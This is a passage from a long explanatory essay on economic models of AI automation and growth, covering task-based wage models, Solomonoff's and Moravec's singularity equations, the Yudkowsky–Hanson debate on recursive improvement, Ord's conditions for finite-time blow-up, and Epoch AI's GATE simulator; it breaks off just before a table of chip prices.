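Suppose 100 workers divide themselves evenly among ten tasks. Output is 10, and each worker earns 0.1. Machines then take over nine of the tasks and do unlimited amounts of them at no cost. If only the original ten workers do the last task, output rises to 100. If the other ninety join them, it rises to 1,000. After that, better machines make no difference, and output can rise further only with more people or people who are better at the last task.

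Each worker in the last task now adds 10 units of output, so the wage there is 100 times the old one whether or not the other 90 workers move into it. If they can't learn the work, they earn nothing, and the ten people already doing it earn all the income.

Machines don't have to be infinitely productive for this. If they did a hundred times as much of the nine tasks as people used to, and the last ten workers stayed in place, output would still rise about ninefold. The elasticity matters far more. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a general formula for workers who stay in place, and Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, give one for workers who move. When a tenth of tasks still need people, the formulas give these increases in output:

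| Elasticity between tasks | Workers stay in place | All workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.7-fold | 27-fold |
| 0.5 | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 0.75 | 1,000-fold | 10,000-fold |

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.3. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates from 0.45 to 0.87, but these are for the elasticity between capital and labour, which may differ.

Growth can be explosive before a bottleneck eventually stops it. Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive if it reaches 30 percent a year. A hundredfold rise in output would require average growth of 58 percent a year over ten years, but only 12 percent over forty.

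### Steady automation, steady growth

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used the task model in 2019 to show that automation can continue indefinitely without speeding up growth. In a simple version by Trammell and Korinek, when machines are plentiful, output depends mainly on the fraction of tasks that still need people. With an elasticity of 0.5, halving that fraction quadruples output, because twice as many people work on each remaining task and half as many tasks limit output. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by 2 percent annually, and some tasks always remain.

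If machines instead take over 1 percent of the original tasks each year, growth starts at 2 percent and rises to 4 percent when half the tasks remain and 23 percent when a tenth remain. In the year when the remaining fraction falls from 2 percent to 1 percent, output quadruples. Because automating the last tasks brings by far the largest gains, Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that slow automation would keep growth slow.

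In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) calls the remaining tasks weak links. He points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s, yet its user is not 100 million times more productive. The computer inverts matrices very quickly, but a person still decides which matrix to invert. Jones thinks that automating intelligence may well speed up growth, but that most of the gains will come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on his essay.

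Jones and Tonetti calculate that unlimited free software would raise American output by only 2 percent, since software accounts for about 2 percent of GDP and they assume an elasticity of 0.5. They put mental work at a third of GDP, and making it free would raise output by less than 20 percent with an elasticity of 0.3. This second calculation leaves the replaced workers idle. If they all moved into the remaining human work, the same equation would give a rise of about 48 percent.

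Jones and Tonetti then simulate two futures. In the first, machines improve relative to people as fast as they have in American business as a whole, by 3.6 percentage points a year. Growth in income per person rises from 2 percent to 2.5 percent by 2075. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, by 9.5 points a year. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, about twice the real rate, passes 6 percent by 2030 and nears 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential task always needs a person.

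In the slower simulation, an economy where machines eventually do every task grows almost identically for 75 years to one where people keep 3 percent of tasks. After that, the first economy explodes, while growth in the second slows to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve at their remaining tasks. We might therefore learn very little from this century's growth statistics about which of the two economies we live in.

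The 3.6-point figure also depends heavily on the assumed pace of past automation. Jones and Tonetti obtained the history of automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each period. If the true pace was half as fast, their estimate of the gap falls to 0.1 points.

In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor objects that the fastest of their scenarios reaches only 13 percent growth by 2040, and expects at least 30 percent because machines will take over tasks sooner. The task model can't settle this disagreement about timing, because the modeller has to supply or estimate the pace of automation.

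### Wages that rise and then collapse

In the Aghion, Jones and Jones model, wages rise with output because people always have something essential to do. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) examines what happens if people run out of essential tasks. Korinek and Suh rank tasks by complexity and let machines handle increasingly complex ones. Wages then depend on a race between automation, which pushes workers out of tasks, and the accumulation of machines, which makes the remaining workers scarce.

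A small example shows how the race works. Let b be the share of tasks that machines can do and K the number of machines per worker, and suppose a machine does those tasks exactly as well as a person. With an elasticity of 0.5, output per worker is

1 / (b²/K + (1 − b)²),

as long as each automated task has at least as many machines as each remaining task has workers.

| Tasks machines can do | Output, 9 machines per worker | Wage, 9 machines | Labour share, 9 machines | Wage, 90 machines |
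|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 | 90% | 3.9 |
| 70% | 6.9 | 4.3 | 62% | 9.9 |
| 80% | 9.0 | 3.2 | 36% | 18.0 |
| 90% | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10% | 27.7 |
| All | 10.0 | 1.0 | 10% | 1.0 |

With nine machines per worker, the wage peaks when machines can do about 70 percent of tasks. At 90 percent, it is back to its starting level of 1, because there are so many workers per remaining task that an extra person adds no more output than an extra machine. With 90 machines per worker, the wage is still near its peak when machines can do 90 percent of tasks, but it also falls to 1 once they can do everything.

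Whether wages eventually collapse depends on whether task complexity has a limit. Korinek and Suh find that wages may rise forever if there are always enough harder tasks that only people can do. If complexity has a limit, machines eventually reach it. In their baseline scenario this takes 20 years, and in the long run output grows by 18 percent a year while wages stagnate at a low level.

Trammell and Korinek argue that there must be a limit to the tasks only people can do. People keep inventing new tasks, but they have a finite set of abilities, and a machine with all those abilities could do the new tasks too. The argument seems right about abilities, but not where customers insist on a human. Korinek suggests that people may keep jobs in childcare, sport, religious services and the oversight of AI for that reason. New tasks can also delay full automation, because by the time machines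 can do all of today's tasks, people will be doing new ones.

The size of the fall in wages is much less certain than the fall itself. Trammell and Korinek show that two versions of the equation can fit all the data from before full automation equally well but predict different wages afterwards. With an elasticity of 0.5, it is easy to construct two such versions whose final wages differ by a factor of four.

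### When computing sets the wage

Since a finite amount of computing can do any task in Restrepo's model, computing also determines what human work is worth. Suppose that replacing an hour of a nurse's work takes a thousand units of computing. Once machines do all the essential work, a nurse who works for an hour frees a thousand units for use elsewhere, and the hour is worth exactly what those units can produce. Total output becomes

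output = A × (computing + human work measured in computing),

where A is the output from one unit of computing. People and computers multiplied each other's output before. Now their contributions simply add up, so output comes to grow at the same rate as computing.

The same equation implies both the wage ceiling and the shrinking labour share. Restrepo estimates that matching one brain takes between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ operations a second, and that all the world's computers together can perform about 10²¹. At the lower figure, the brains of eight billion people have 8,000 times the capacity of the computers, and computing capacity would have to double 13 times to bring the labour share down to a half. At the higher figure, it would have to double about 23 times.

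This model has no finite-time singularity. Restrepo assumes a path for computing instead of deriving it from output, so output can become infinite in finite time only if computing does. Letting machines do research as well raises output's growth rate to a fixed multiple of computing's growth rate.

Some human work remains. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, such as hospitality and crafts. The economy can keep growing even if the amount of supplementary work never increases, so automating that work may not be worth the computing it would require. But people who do it still earn less than it would cost to replace them, because otherwise someone would automate their work.

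The transition to this outcome could be gradual or abrupt. If computing is scarce, machines take over tasks gradually and wages change without sudden jumps. If computing is plentiful and only the software is missing, each breakthrough replaces workers immediately. People with the last skill that machines lack may earn a large premium, then lose it suddenly when machines acquire that skill.

Restrepo also argues that workers as a group can't end up with lower wages than before. If they did, some of them could withdraw from the AI economy and produce what they used to. This assumes that they don't need any resources the machines also use. Without land or energy, for example, they could hardly produce what they did before.

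### Where the models part company

These models share most of their equations, but they reach very different results:

| Model | Essential work left for people | Long-run growth | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aghion, Jones and Jones | A shrinking share of tasks | Steady | Rise with output |
| Jones and Tonetti, 3% never automated | A fixed share of tasks | Falls to about 0.5% | Rise about as slowly as output |
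| Korinek and Suh, baseline | None after 20 years | 18% | Rise, then collapse |
| Restrepo | None | As fast as computing | Capped by computing costs |
| Trammell and Korinek, with land and perfect substitutes | None | Well above today's | Fall towards zero |

O'Neill and colleagues attribute the wide range of growth forecasts largely to disagreement over whether to expect AGI. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, puts more weight on how seriously each side takes weak links. In models that assume very capable machines, the results depend mainly on whether humans still do any essential task, how fast computing can grow, and whether land or energy runs short.

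### One task that machines never learn

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, changes one assumption in Restrepo's model. Moravec's paradox is the observation that mathematics is easy for computers while tasks such as walking or folding laundry are hard. Bara therefore splits work into mental and physical tasks and supposes that at least one essential physical task cannot be automated, however much computing is available. He combines mental and physical work in a Cobb–Douglas function and shows that the labour share then settles at the exponent on physical work instead of falling to zero.

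This result depends on the Cobb–Douglas form. As with capital and labour, an elasticity of 0.5 would push the labour share towards 100 percent and stop growth, while an elasticity of 2 would push the share towards zero even though people still did all the physical work. So Bara is right that an essential human task can protect the labour share, but only if computing is a poor enough substitute for that task.

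If physical work can be automated but takes far more computing than mental work, it protects workers only temporarily. In Bara's example, it takes ten million times as much computing, and computing grows by 22 percent a year. Machines take over mental work after 11.5 years and physical work after 92, when the labour share drops to zero. The example assumes all the world's AI computing but only half a million workers. With a workforce the size of America's, both changes would come about 29 years later.

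Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect a different task, checking what machines have done, to stay human. They argue that the cost of doing work falls with the price of computing, while the cost of verifying it depends on human time and experience. They note that the first popular AI products produced things people could check in seconds, such as chat replies, images and short pieces of code. A long project is much harder to check. Firms have an incentive to use unchecked work anyway, since they keep the profits while others bear part of the risk. Measured output could then rise even if much of the work failed to do what people wanted.

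The supply of checkers may also shrink. People learn to judge work by doing simpler versions of it, and machines take over those jobs first. Catalini and colleagues cite a 16 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI.

They reply to Restrepo that the economy would still need people, and that even 1 percent of essential human oversight would prevent a singularity. Such oversight would keep output finite, but the limit could be very high. If every hundred hours of work needed one hour of human checking, and everyone became a checker, the economy could do a hundred times as much work as its people could do alone.

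Restrepo could answer that checking is just another task that takes a finite amount of computing. Catalini and colleagues object that AI systems checking other AI systems share their blind spots. Shared blind spots are a good reason to distrust a machine that checks its own work, but they don't show that no machine could do the checking. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a harsher case, in which unreliable AI leaves a quarter of tasks to people and the elasticity of substitution is one third. Even if all workers moved to those tasks, output would rise only eightfold. Over ten years, that is growth of 23 percent a year, which is below their threshold for explosive growth.

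### Computing, land and energy

Even with no human bottleneck, the number of machine workers depends on the supply of chips. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if software were as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could do the thinking of about 10 million people. The stock of chips had doubled roughly every ten months for six years. At that pace, it could do the thinking of the entire American workforce of 165 million in a little over three years, and Bara's estimate of 92 years until machines take over physical work would shrink to 22. The accuracy of a forecast based on Restrepo's model therefore depends on its forecast of chip production.

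Trammell and Korinek's most robust finding is that automating production would raise growth sharply even if research were not automated, because machines could then build more machines. Wages might rise or fall. If land is not scarce, they rise quickly when machines are good but imperfect substitutes for people. If land is scarce and technology improves only machines, Trammell and Korinek's condition for wages to keep rising amounts to an elasticity of substitution below 1 divided by land's share of income. The elasticity would have to exceed 20 before wages fell if land's share were 5 percent, but only about 4.3 if it were the 23 percent implied by Hanson's numbers.

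Wages can also fall without any shortage of land, because workers need equipment and its owners may prefer to invest in robots instead. In Trammell and Korinek's example, if a third of the income from human-staffed production goes to equipment owners, making robots four times as productive halves the wage, unless workers' productivity rises enough to compensate.

Land and energy are unlikely to stop growth soon. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching Earth. Built-up areas cover only 1.5 percent of habitable land. Even if resource use rose in step with output, these limits would leave room for roughly a hundredfold increase, or about 17 years of 30 percent annual growth.

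Erdil and Besiroglu also estimated how likely various other objections are to prevent explosive growth:

| Objection | Chance that it prevents explosive growth | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Governments will restrict AI | Unlikely | The rewards are huge, and rival countries would have to cooperate for decades |
| Land, energy or capital will run short | Unlikely | The limits are far away |
| Automation will be slow | Unlikely | The last tasks bring the largest gains |
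| AI will be too unreliable to use alone | Unlikely | It would have to leave many tasks to people |
| Research will be harder than expected | Very unlikely | Cheap machine workers could be enough without new technology |
| Statistics will miss the growth | Unlikely | Statistical agencies show no consistent bias |

On regulation, they point out that England banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers defeated both bans between the 1780s and the 1840s.

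Even if each objection is unlikely to be right, there can be a good chance that at least one is. If each of the six had a 15 percent chance of being right and they were independent, the chance that all of them were wrong would be only 38 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that the objections aren't independent, because a low elasticity would strengthen several of them at once. In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about 50 percent.

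### Comparative advantage when workers can be copied

The principle of comparative advantage is correct, but it doesn't guarantee people a living wage. Economists often cite it in answer to fears about human jobs, arguing that even if machines are better at everything, people should be able to earn a living from the work where their disadvantage is smallest.

Suppose a machine can complete 100 tax returns or clean 10 rooms in an hour, while a person can complete one return or clean one room. Each room cleaned by a machine means ten fewer returns, compared with one fewer when a person cleans it, so people have a comparative advantage in cleaning. If the number of machines is fixed and a tax return sells for $10, cleaning a room by machine costs $100 in lost returns, so a person can earn up to $100 an hour as a cleaner.

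Now suppose anyone can make another machine and run it for $2 an hour. Competition pushes the price of a tax return down to 2 cents and the price of a clean room to 20 cents. People still have a comparative advantage in cleaning and still earn ten times as much from it as from tax returns, but their wage is now 20 cents an hour.

The wage was high in the first case because machines were scarce, so their time was too valuable to spend on cleaning. Restrepo makes a similar point about trade between countries. A country large enough to produce both goods sets the prices, and its small trading partner has to accept them. Machines that people can copy cheaply are like a trading partner that can grow to any size.

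Whether anyone could live on 20 cents an hour depends on the prices of food and housing. If machines made both cheaper by the same proportion as cleaning, a cleaner might be no worse off than before. But growing food takes land, and the owners of machines may want that land for solar panels and data centres. If a day's food and shelter still cost $5, eight hours of cleaning would pay for less than a third of it.

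## When research by machines makes growth accelerate without limit

If anyone can run a machine worker for $2 an hour, some of those workers can do research, including research into cheaper machines. Hanson and Restrepo mostly leave this out. They assume a rate of improvement in computing and work out what happens to output and wages. In Solomonoff's earlier model, money buys machine computer scientists, who make computing cheaper, so the same money buys more of them the next year.

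### Buying computer scientists

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, needed only two equations. Let c be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with the people alone counted as 1. R is yearly spending on machine researchers, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys, which also starts at 1. Then

change in c per year = R × x

growth rate of x = a × c.

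Solomonoff set a at 0.173, so that computing power per dollar doubles every four years, as it did in his day, while only people work on it. Once there are as many machine researchers as human ones, it doubles every two years.

Dividing the change in x by the change in c removes time from the problem and gives x = 1 + a(c² − 1)/(2R). Putting this into the first equation leaves

change in c per year = R + a(c² − 1)/2.

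Because of the c², when a large community becomes ten times larger, it grows a hundred times as fast. For any positive R, the community becomes infinite at a finite date. If R is 1, each year's budget would, at the starting price, buy as many machine researchers as there are human ones.

| Yearly spending, R | Time until the community is infinite |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 years |
| 0.1 | 11.0 years |
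| 0.01 | 21.4 years |

Solomonoff's published figures of 4.62, 11.11 and 21.51 years are each about a tenth of a year too long. Cutting the budget by 99 percent delays the infinity by only 17 years. The budget never grows in this model, so all of the acceleration comes from falling prices.

Nearly all of the growth comes at the end. With R at 0.1, the community is 1.9 times its original size after five years and 12 times after ten. It grows to 100 times only six weeks before the model reaches infinity, and by then computing power per dollar is doubling every two weeks.

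Solomonoff guessed that hardware as powerful as a human brain cost $10 million in 1985, and that ten thousand such machines would cost $100 million in 2025. Spending $10 million a year from then on corresponds to R = 0.1, and growth becomes infinite in 2036. He took the hardware trend fairly seriously but was much less sure about the software, because he thought the necessary general theory of problem solving could take one to fifty years to develop.

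### How little it takes

The roboticist Hans Moravec dropped the budget and let people and computers add to knowledge side by side. In Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, W is the world's knowledge and V is the speed of computers. Each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed by the same factor, so V = e^W. People add to knowledge at a steady rate of 1, and computers at a rate of V:

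change in W = 1 + V.

While V is small, computer speed doubles at regular intervals, as in Moore's law. If the interval is two years, computers contribute 1 percent as much as people do, 13 years before speed becomes infinite, and the same amount as people two years before. A plot of computer speed would look almost perfectly exponential until the last few years.

Moravec thought V = e^W was surely too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of adding to it. He weakened the assumption step by step and found that knowledge still became infinite in finite time when computing power rose only with the square of knowledge, but not when the two rose in proportion.

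Four years later, Moravec (2003) returned to the problem in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, using a single equation in which x grows at a rate equal to x raised to some power. He shows that x reaches infinity in a finite time if the power is above 1. In his time units, this happens at time 1 for a power of 2, time 10 for a power of 1.1 and time 100 for a power of 1.01.

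### Two brakes on research

None of these equations directly includes the main reason to doubt an explosion, which is that research gets harder. The semi-endogenous equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 does:

change in A per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β).

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each of them is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, represents duplicated effort. If λ is 0.8, twice as many researchers get only 1.74 times as much done, because some of them work on the same thing or get in each other's way. The exponent β represents ideas becoming harder to find. If β is 0.5, the growth rate that a given number of researchers can achieve falls by 29 percent each time technology doubles.

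With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows towards zero. Jones attributed two centuries of steady growth to a rising population, which better technology had made possible.

Machine researchers replace the rising population with something much faster. Suppose AI can do research as well as a person, and let A now be the efficiency of its software. With a stock of computing power C, the number of researchers is

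L = C × A,

since software that needs half as much computing lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

change in A per year = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β).

Growth explodes if λ is larger than β, which puts the combined exponent, 1 + λ − β, above 1. A 1 percent gain in efficiency supplies 1 percent more researchers, who raise research output by λ percent, but it also makes the next gain β percent harder to find.

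The next table keeps computing power fixed, sets λ at 0.8 and assumes that the first doubling of efficiency takes a year.

| β | Each doubling takes | Efficiency after 5 years | Infinite after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15% longer than the last | 16-fold | never |
| 0.8 | as long as the last | 32-fold | never |
| 0.7 | 7% less time than the last | 59-fold | 14.9 years |
| 0.5 | 19% less time than the last | 11,000-fold | 5.3 years |

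After two years, the first three rows stand at 3.7, 4.0 and 4.2, so early data could hardly tell them apart.

Solomonoff doubted the first brake. In an afterthought to his essay, he argued that doubling a machine's capacity should more than double its scientific output, because the parts of one machine can share everything they know, while human scientists have to talk to each other. In Jones's terms, λ would be above 1 for machines. His only evidence was this comparison, but the usual limit on λ comes from studying people.

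### Several kinds of research at once

Better software and better chips both make machine researchers cheaper, and a richer economy can afford more of them. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) extend the semi-endogenous model to a network of research sectors. They find a technological feedback loop, in which progress in each sector makes research in the others more productive, and an economic one, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

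Suppose, for illustration, that 1 percent more software researchers eventually make software 0.9 percent more efficient, which is what Jones's equation implies if λ/β is 0.9. The more efficient software supplies 0.9 percent more machine researchers, who improve the software by a further 0.81 percent, and so on. Each round is 0.9 times the size of the last, so the improvements add up to about 9 percent and growth does not explode.

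If machines also do 5 percent of the research on chips, 1 percent more machine researchers count as only 0.05 percent more chip researchers. But if 1 percent more research effort eventually makes chips 4 percent better, this still adds 0.2 percent to the number of machine researchers. Each round is now 1.1 times as large as the last, so growth accelerates without limit. If machines did only 2 percent of the chip research, each round would be 0.98 times as large as the last, and growth would not accelerate without limit.

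A little automation outside software can therefore matter a great deal. In the best-known simulation result of Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere produce a singularity within six years. The simulation assumes these levels of automation and doesn't predict when anyone will reach them. It is calibrated to trends in AI progress, so it also assumes that research will continue to yield similar returns when machines do it.

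Tasks that only people can do might hold back research, as they might hold back production. Davidson and colleagues find that such bottlenecks don't overturn their result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough, but we can't tell independently from the task models whether it will.

### Does each improvement pay for the next?

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) also focuses on the size of each round of improvement compared with the last. Yudkowsky calls this ratio k, after the symbol in nuclear physics for the average number of neutrons that each neutron goes on to produce. If k is below 1, each improvement in thinking leads to a smaller one, and the process dies out. If k is slightly above 1, he expects the economy to speed up gradually. If k is far above 1 and the rounds are short, a single AI might overtake the rest of the world.

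Hanson (1998), in *Here are comments on Vinge's Singularity*, gave reasons to expect a low k. Engineers make the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more work. Suppose an engineer repeatedly redesigns itself to be 1 percent smarter, and the first step takes a year. If the task never gets harder, as Hanson thought believers in an explosion were assuming, each step takes about 1 percent less time than the one before, and infinitely many steps fit into 101 years. If each step instead needs 2 percent more work than the last, the steps get longer, and infinitely many of them can't fit into any finite time.

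He gave the example of schools, which teach the most valuable concepts first, so more schooling eventually adds less to productivity. He also noted that for decades computers had made chip designers more capable without speeding up Moore's law, because chips had become harder to design.

Hanson also pointed out that a smarter workforce makes some kinds of production cheaper only once, so world output jumps and then grows at the same rate as before. Jones's equation gives the same result when the number of researchers rises once and then stays constant. The result changes when the improved technology supplies the next batch of researchers, but it never did in Hanson's examples, such as computers that helped chip designers without replacing them.

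Yudkowsky looked for evidence in human evolution. Natural selection improved our ancestors' minds for millions of years, and he sees no sign that each improvement took ten times as long as the one before. The improvements also didn't require exponentially larger brains, since human brains are only about four times as large as chimpanzee brains. And brains grew even though they use about a fifth of the body's energy. If extra thinking had brought little benefit, brains should have shrunk as they became more efficient, doing the same work with less energy.

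Natural selection was a steady outside pressure. An AI that improves itself would apply more pressure as it got smarter, and Yudkowsky argues that it should climb the same curve much faster. How much faster depends on the shape of the curve:

| How intelligence rises with total past effort | Growth when effort per year is proportional to intelligence |
|---|---|
| As its square root | Straight line |
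| In proportion | Exponential |
| As its power of 1.5 | Infinite at a finite date |

Yudkowsky describes the evolutionary curve as linear or moderately steeper than linear. His description covers both of the last two rows, and fossils can't show which one is correct.

He also discusses the possibility that much of humanity's advantage was a one-time gain from acquiring language, which let people build on one another's discoveries. Going from no shared knowledge to a little may matter far more than going from a little to a lot. But he notes that the printing press seems to have brought another large gain long after speech and writing, and that AIs that copy skills directly might bring one more.

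Hanson is right that research gets harder, and the history of chips supports him. This shows that β is above zero, but not that it is too large for an explosion, which requires β to be smaller than λ. Yudkowsky's evidence comes from a process that did no research. The argument depends on the values of β and λ for AI research, which neither of them measured.

### More researchers or better ones

Yudkowsky's second complaint applies to every equation in this section so far. Hanson's growth model covers an economy that makes more and more workers of roughly human ability. Yudkowsky thinks this neglects the larger gains, since no number of chimpanzees could do the intellectual work of a human. He would use computing power to make minds faster, larger or better designed before using it to make more of them. Hanson replied to a draft that leaving something out of a model doesn't mean considering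 it negligible.

The recent research models have the same gap, since L = C × A adds researchers without making any of them smarter. Ord calls the result a labour explosion. He regards it as something like a lower bound, because an AI could also work on becoming more intelligent, and the best strategy presumably combines adding researchers with making them smarter.

It is a lower bound on the speed of progress, though, and doesn't guarantee a superhuman mind. Much recent progress in AI comes from training on problems whose answers a program can check. Ord suggests that performance on other problems might level off, even with unlimited computing power.

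An equation for intelligence itself would need a scale for measuring it, and there is no agreed one. Whether progress counts as exponential or faster can depend on the scale chosen. Chess programs, for example, have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating for players. But Elo is logarithmic, with every 400 points multiplying the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, so the same programs have improved roughly exponentially when measured by those odds. A finite-time singularity is less sensitive to the choice of scale, because when a quantity goes to infinity, its logarithm does too.

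### Between exponential growth and infinity

Ord gives a test for whether faster-than-exponential growth reaches infinity. Suppose A grows at a speed f(A), where f can be any positive function. Climbing a small step dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), and the time for the whole climb is the sum of all the steps:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from the starting level to infinity.

If this total is finite, there is a finite-time singularity. Ord calls this the blow-up condition.

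If A grows at a rate of A × log A, it grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite. Mathematicians call this double exponential growth. The second doubling takes about half as long as the first, the third about a third as long, and so on. If the first takes a year, ten doublings take about 2.9 years, a hundred take 5.2 and a million take 14.4, and the total time keeps rising without limit. Moravec found in 2003 that if the logarithm is squared, A becomes infinite in a finite time. The doublings then shorten roughly as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, so if the first takes a year, all of them together take less than two.

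Double exponential growth could arise if each AI researcher's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of colleagues. Kurzweil argued for the same formula in a discussion with Moravec and Vinge, because he thought the value of a network to each user grows with the logarithm of its size.

Ord admits that this zone is narrow and that either of Jones's brakes could easily push growth out of it. It still shows that accelerating growth in the data can be mistaken for the start of a run to infinity. If growth were 10 percent in one month, 20 in the next and 30 in the one after, and the pattern continued, A would grow spectacularly but remain finite on every date.

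### The length of each round

The narrow zone becomes much wider once improvement happens in steps. The first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, shows why the length of a step matters. Yudkowsky reports that its k was 1.0006 and that its neutron output doubled every two minutes. The doubling took that long only because 0.6 percent of the neutrons appeared with a delay. If k had been 1.0006 without the delayed neutrons, output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

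Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time needed to go once around the loop. For AI, this might be the time one system takes to design and train the next. Differential equations like Solomonoff's assume that every improvement starts to help immediately, but in practice a half-trained model does no research.

One rule with strongly increasing returns adds A² to A in each generation. Starting from 1, A grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 over five generations. In the continuous version, A reaches infinity after one generation time, when the stepwise version has only reached 2. If the generation time is fixed, A stays finite at every date under any rule, because only finitely many generations fit before that date and each adds a finite amount.

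To reach infinity, the generations themselves must shrink towards zero. Ord proves that two conditions are necessary and together sufficient:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The improvements add up to an infinite total.

He calls the first the Zeno condition, after Zeno's puzzle about completing infinitely many steps in a finite time. If either condition fails, the other cannot make up for it. His two examples show how odd the results can be.

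In one model, the nth generation takes 1/n of a year and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A reaches 2,048 after three generations and has 620 digits after the fourth. The model has no finite-time singularity, because the total time the generations take, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … years, grows without limit.

In the second example, the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, which is only slightly less than in the first, and adds just 1/n to A. Here A does become infinite, after about 101 years. But after a million generations, about 13 years from the start, A has risen only from 1 to about 15. The first path would be far more alarming to live through, so whether a growth path becomes infinite is a poor guide to how dramatic it will be.

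Generation times are unlikely to get close to zero. Ord's examples range from seconds for changes to the software wrapped around a model, through months for better training methods, to decades for a new way of printing chips. The fast loops improve only a small part of the system and would probably soon run out of improvements. Another contributor to the 1998 comments on Vinge argued that research in general has the same limit, because even a very fast mind has to run experiments and wait for the results.

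Suppose the first generation takes a year, and each one raises A by 10 percent and takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Under this formula, A reaches infinity after ten years. If no generation can take less than a week, the formula holds for 9.8 years, by which time A is 37 times its starting level. After that, A grows exponentially, by a factor of 142 a year, and is about 90 times its starting level at the ten-year mark.

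Ord expects growth to speed up until generations can't get any shorter, followed by steady exponential growth at machine speed and then a plateau. Since so much depends on the generation time, he suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report theirs. This seems sensible, because generation times are much easier to measure than β.

### What an infinity in a model stands for

Solomonoff didn't believe the infinity in his model. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means that the equations stop being valid near it. Sandberg compares it to the infinities in Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity, which show where those theories stop applying. Near an infinity, a factor that the modeller could safely leave out earlier becomes the most important one in the system.

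Solomonoff named the likely candidate in his model, which is that computing can't keep getting cheaper forever. Adding such a limit shows which of his conclusions depend on leaving it out. With R at 0.1:

| Computing can get cheaper by at most | The limit takes over | Community at that moment | Growth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 4 months before the infinity | 34 times the original | 100 communities a year |
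| 1 million times | 4 days before the infinity | about 1,070 times | 100,000 communities a year |

The limit hardly affects when growth becomes extremely fast, but it almost entirely determines how large the community becomes. Solomonoff expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold within the 11 years. That forecast is modest enough to roughly hold even with the lower limit, under which the community reaches that size about four months late. A forecast of a millionfold increase would have depended on a guess about the limit, even if it seemed to follow from the equations.

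Ord lists several things that could set the limit, including the best possible silicon chip, the best possible neural network, the data available for training, and the amount of energy and matter within reach. Some of these may stop progress long before an AI comes close to the intelligence physics allows, so two explosions that start from different technologies might stop at very different levels.

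Some infinities result only from the unit of measurement, so no limit is needed to rule them out. If a machine fails at 10 percent of its tasks and the failure rate falls by two percentage points a year, the average number of tasks per failure rises from 10 to 12.5, 16.7, 25, 50 and, after five years, infinity. The machine is then perfectly reliable at those tasks, which may be worth a lot of money, but it can't do any new kinds of task.

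Growth that reaches a real limit can end in collapse rather than levelling off gently. Sandberg describes a model of cities by the physicist Geoffrey West and his colleagues, in which larger cities produce more per person, so growth accelerates towards infinity. They expect resources to run short first, after which the city shrinks and eventually collapses. A big enough innovation can restart growth, but growth then heads towards infinity again, and each new innovation has to come sooner than the last.

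## Simulators of the whole economy

Solomonoff fixed the yearly budget for machine researchers, Restrepo fixed the growth of computing, and the task models mostly fix the pace of automation. In a real economy, these would depend on each other. If machines took over more work, output would rise and people could spend more on computers, which would let machines take over still more work. A simulator calculates these quantities together, year by year, from assumptions the user can change.

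In March 2025, the research group Epoch AI released an online simulator of the world economy from 2025 onwards. *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, sets out its equations.

### From money to computing

GATE measures AI resources as effective compute, which is the number of operations the world's AI chips can perform in a year multiplied by software efficiency. Better software improves every chip already in use, but a better chip design helps only once someone buys the new chips. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, knew of no earlier model that made this distinction.

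Research improves hardware and software according to Jones's semi-endogenous equation, with spending in place of the number of researchers. Hardware and software also each have a ceiling. By default, software can become at most 10,000 times as efficient as in 2025, and progress slows as it approaches that limit. At 100 times its 2025 efficiency, software is halfway to the ceiling in orders of magnitude, and its growth rate is half what it would be without the ceiling.

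Chip factories take about two years to build, so the model includes adjustment costs, the extra cost of expanding in a hurry. With the default values, its formula gives these prices:

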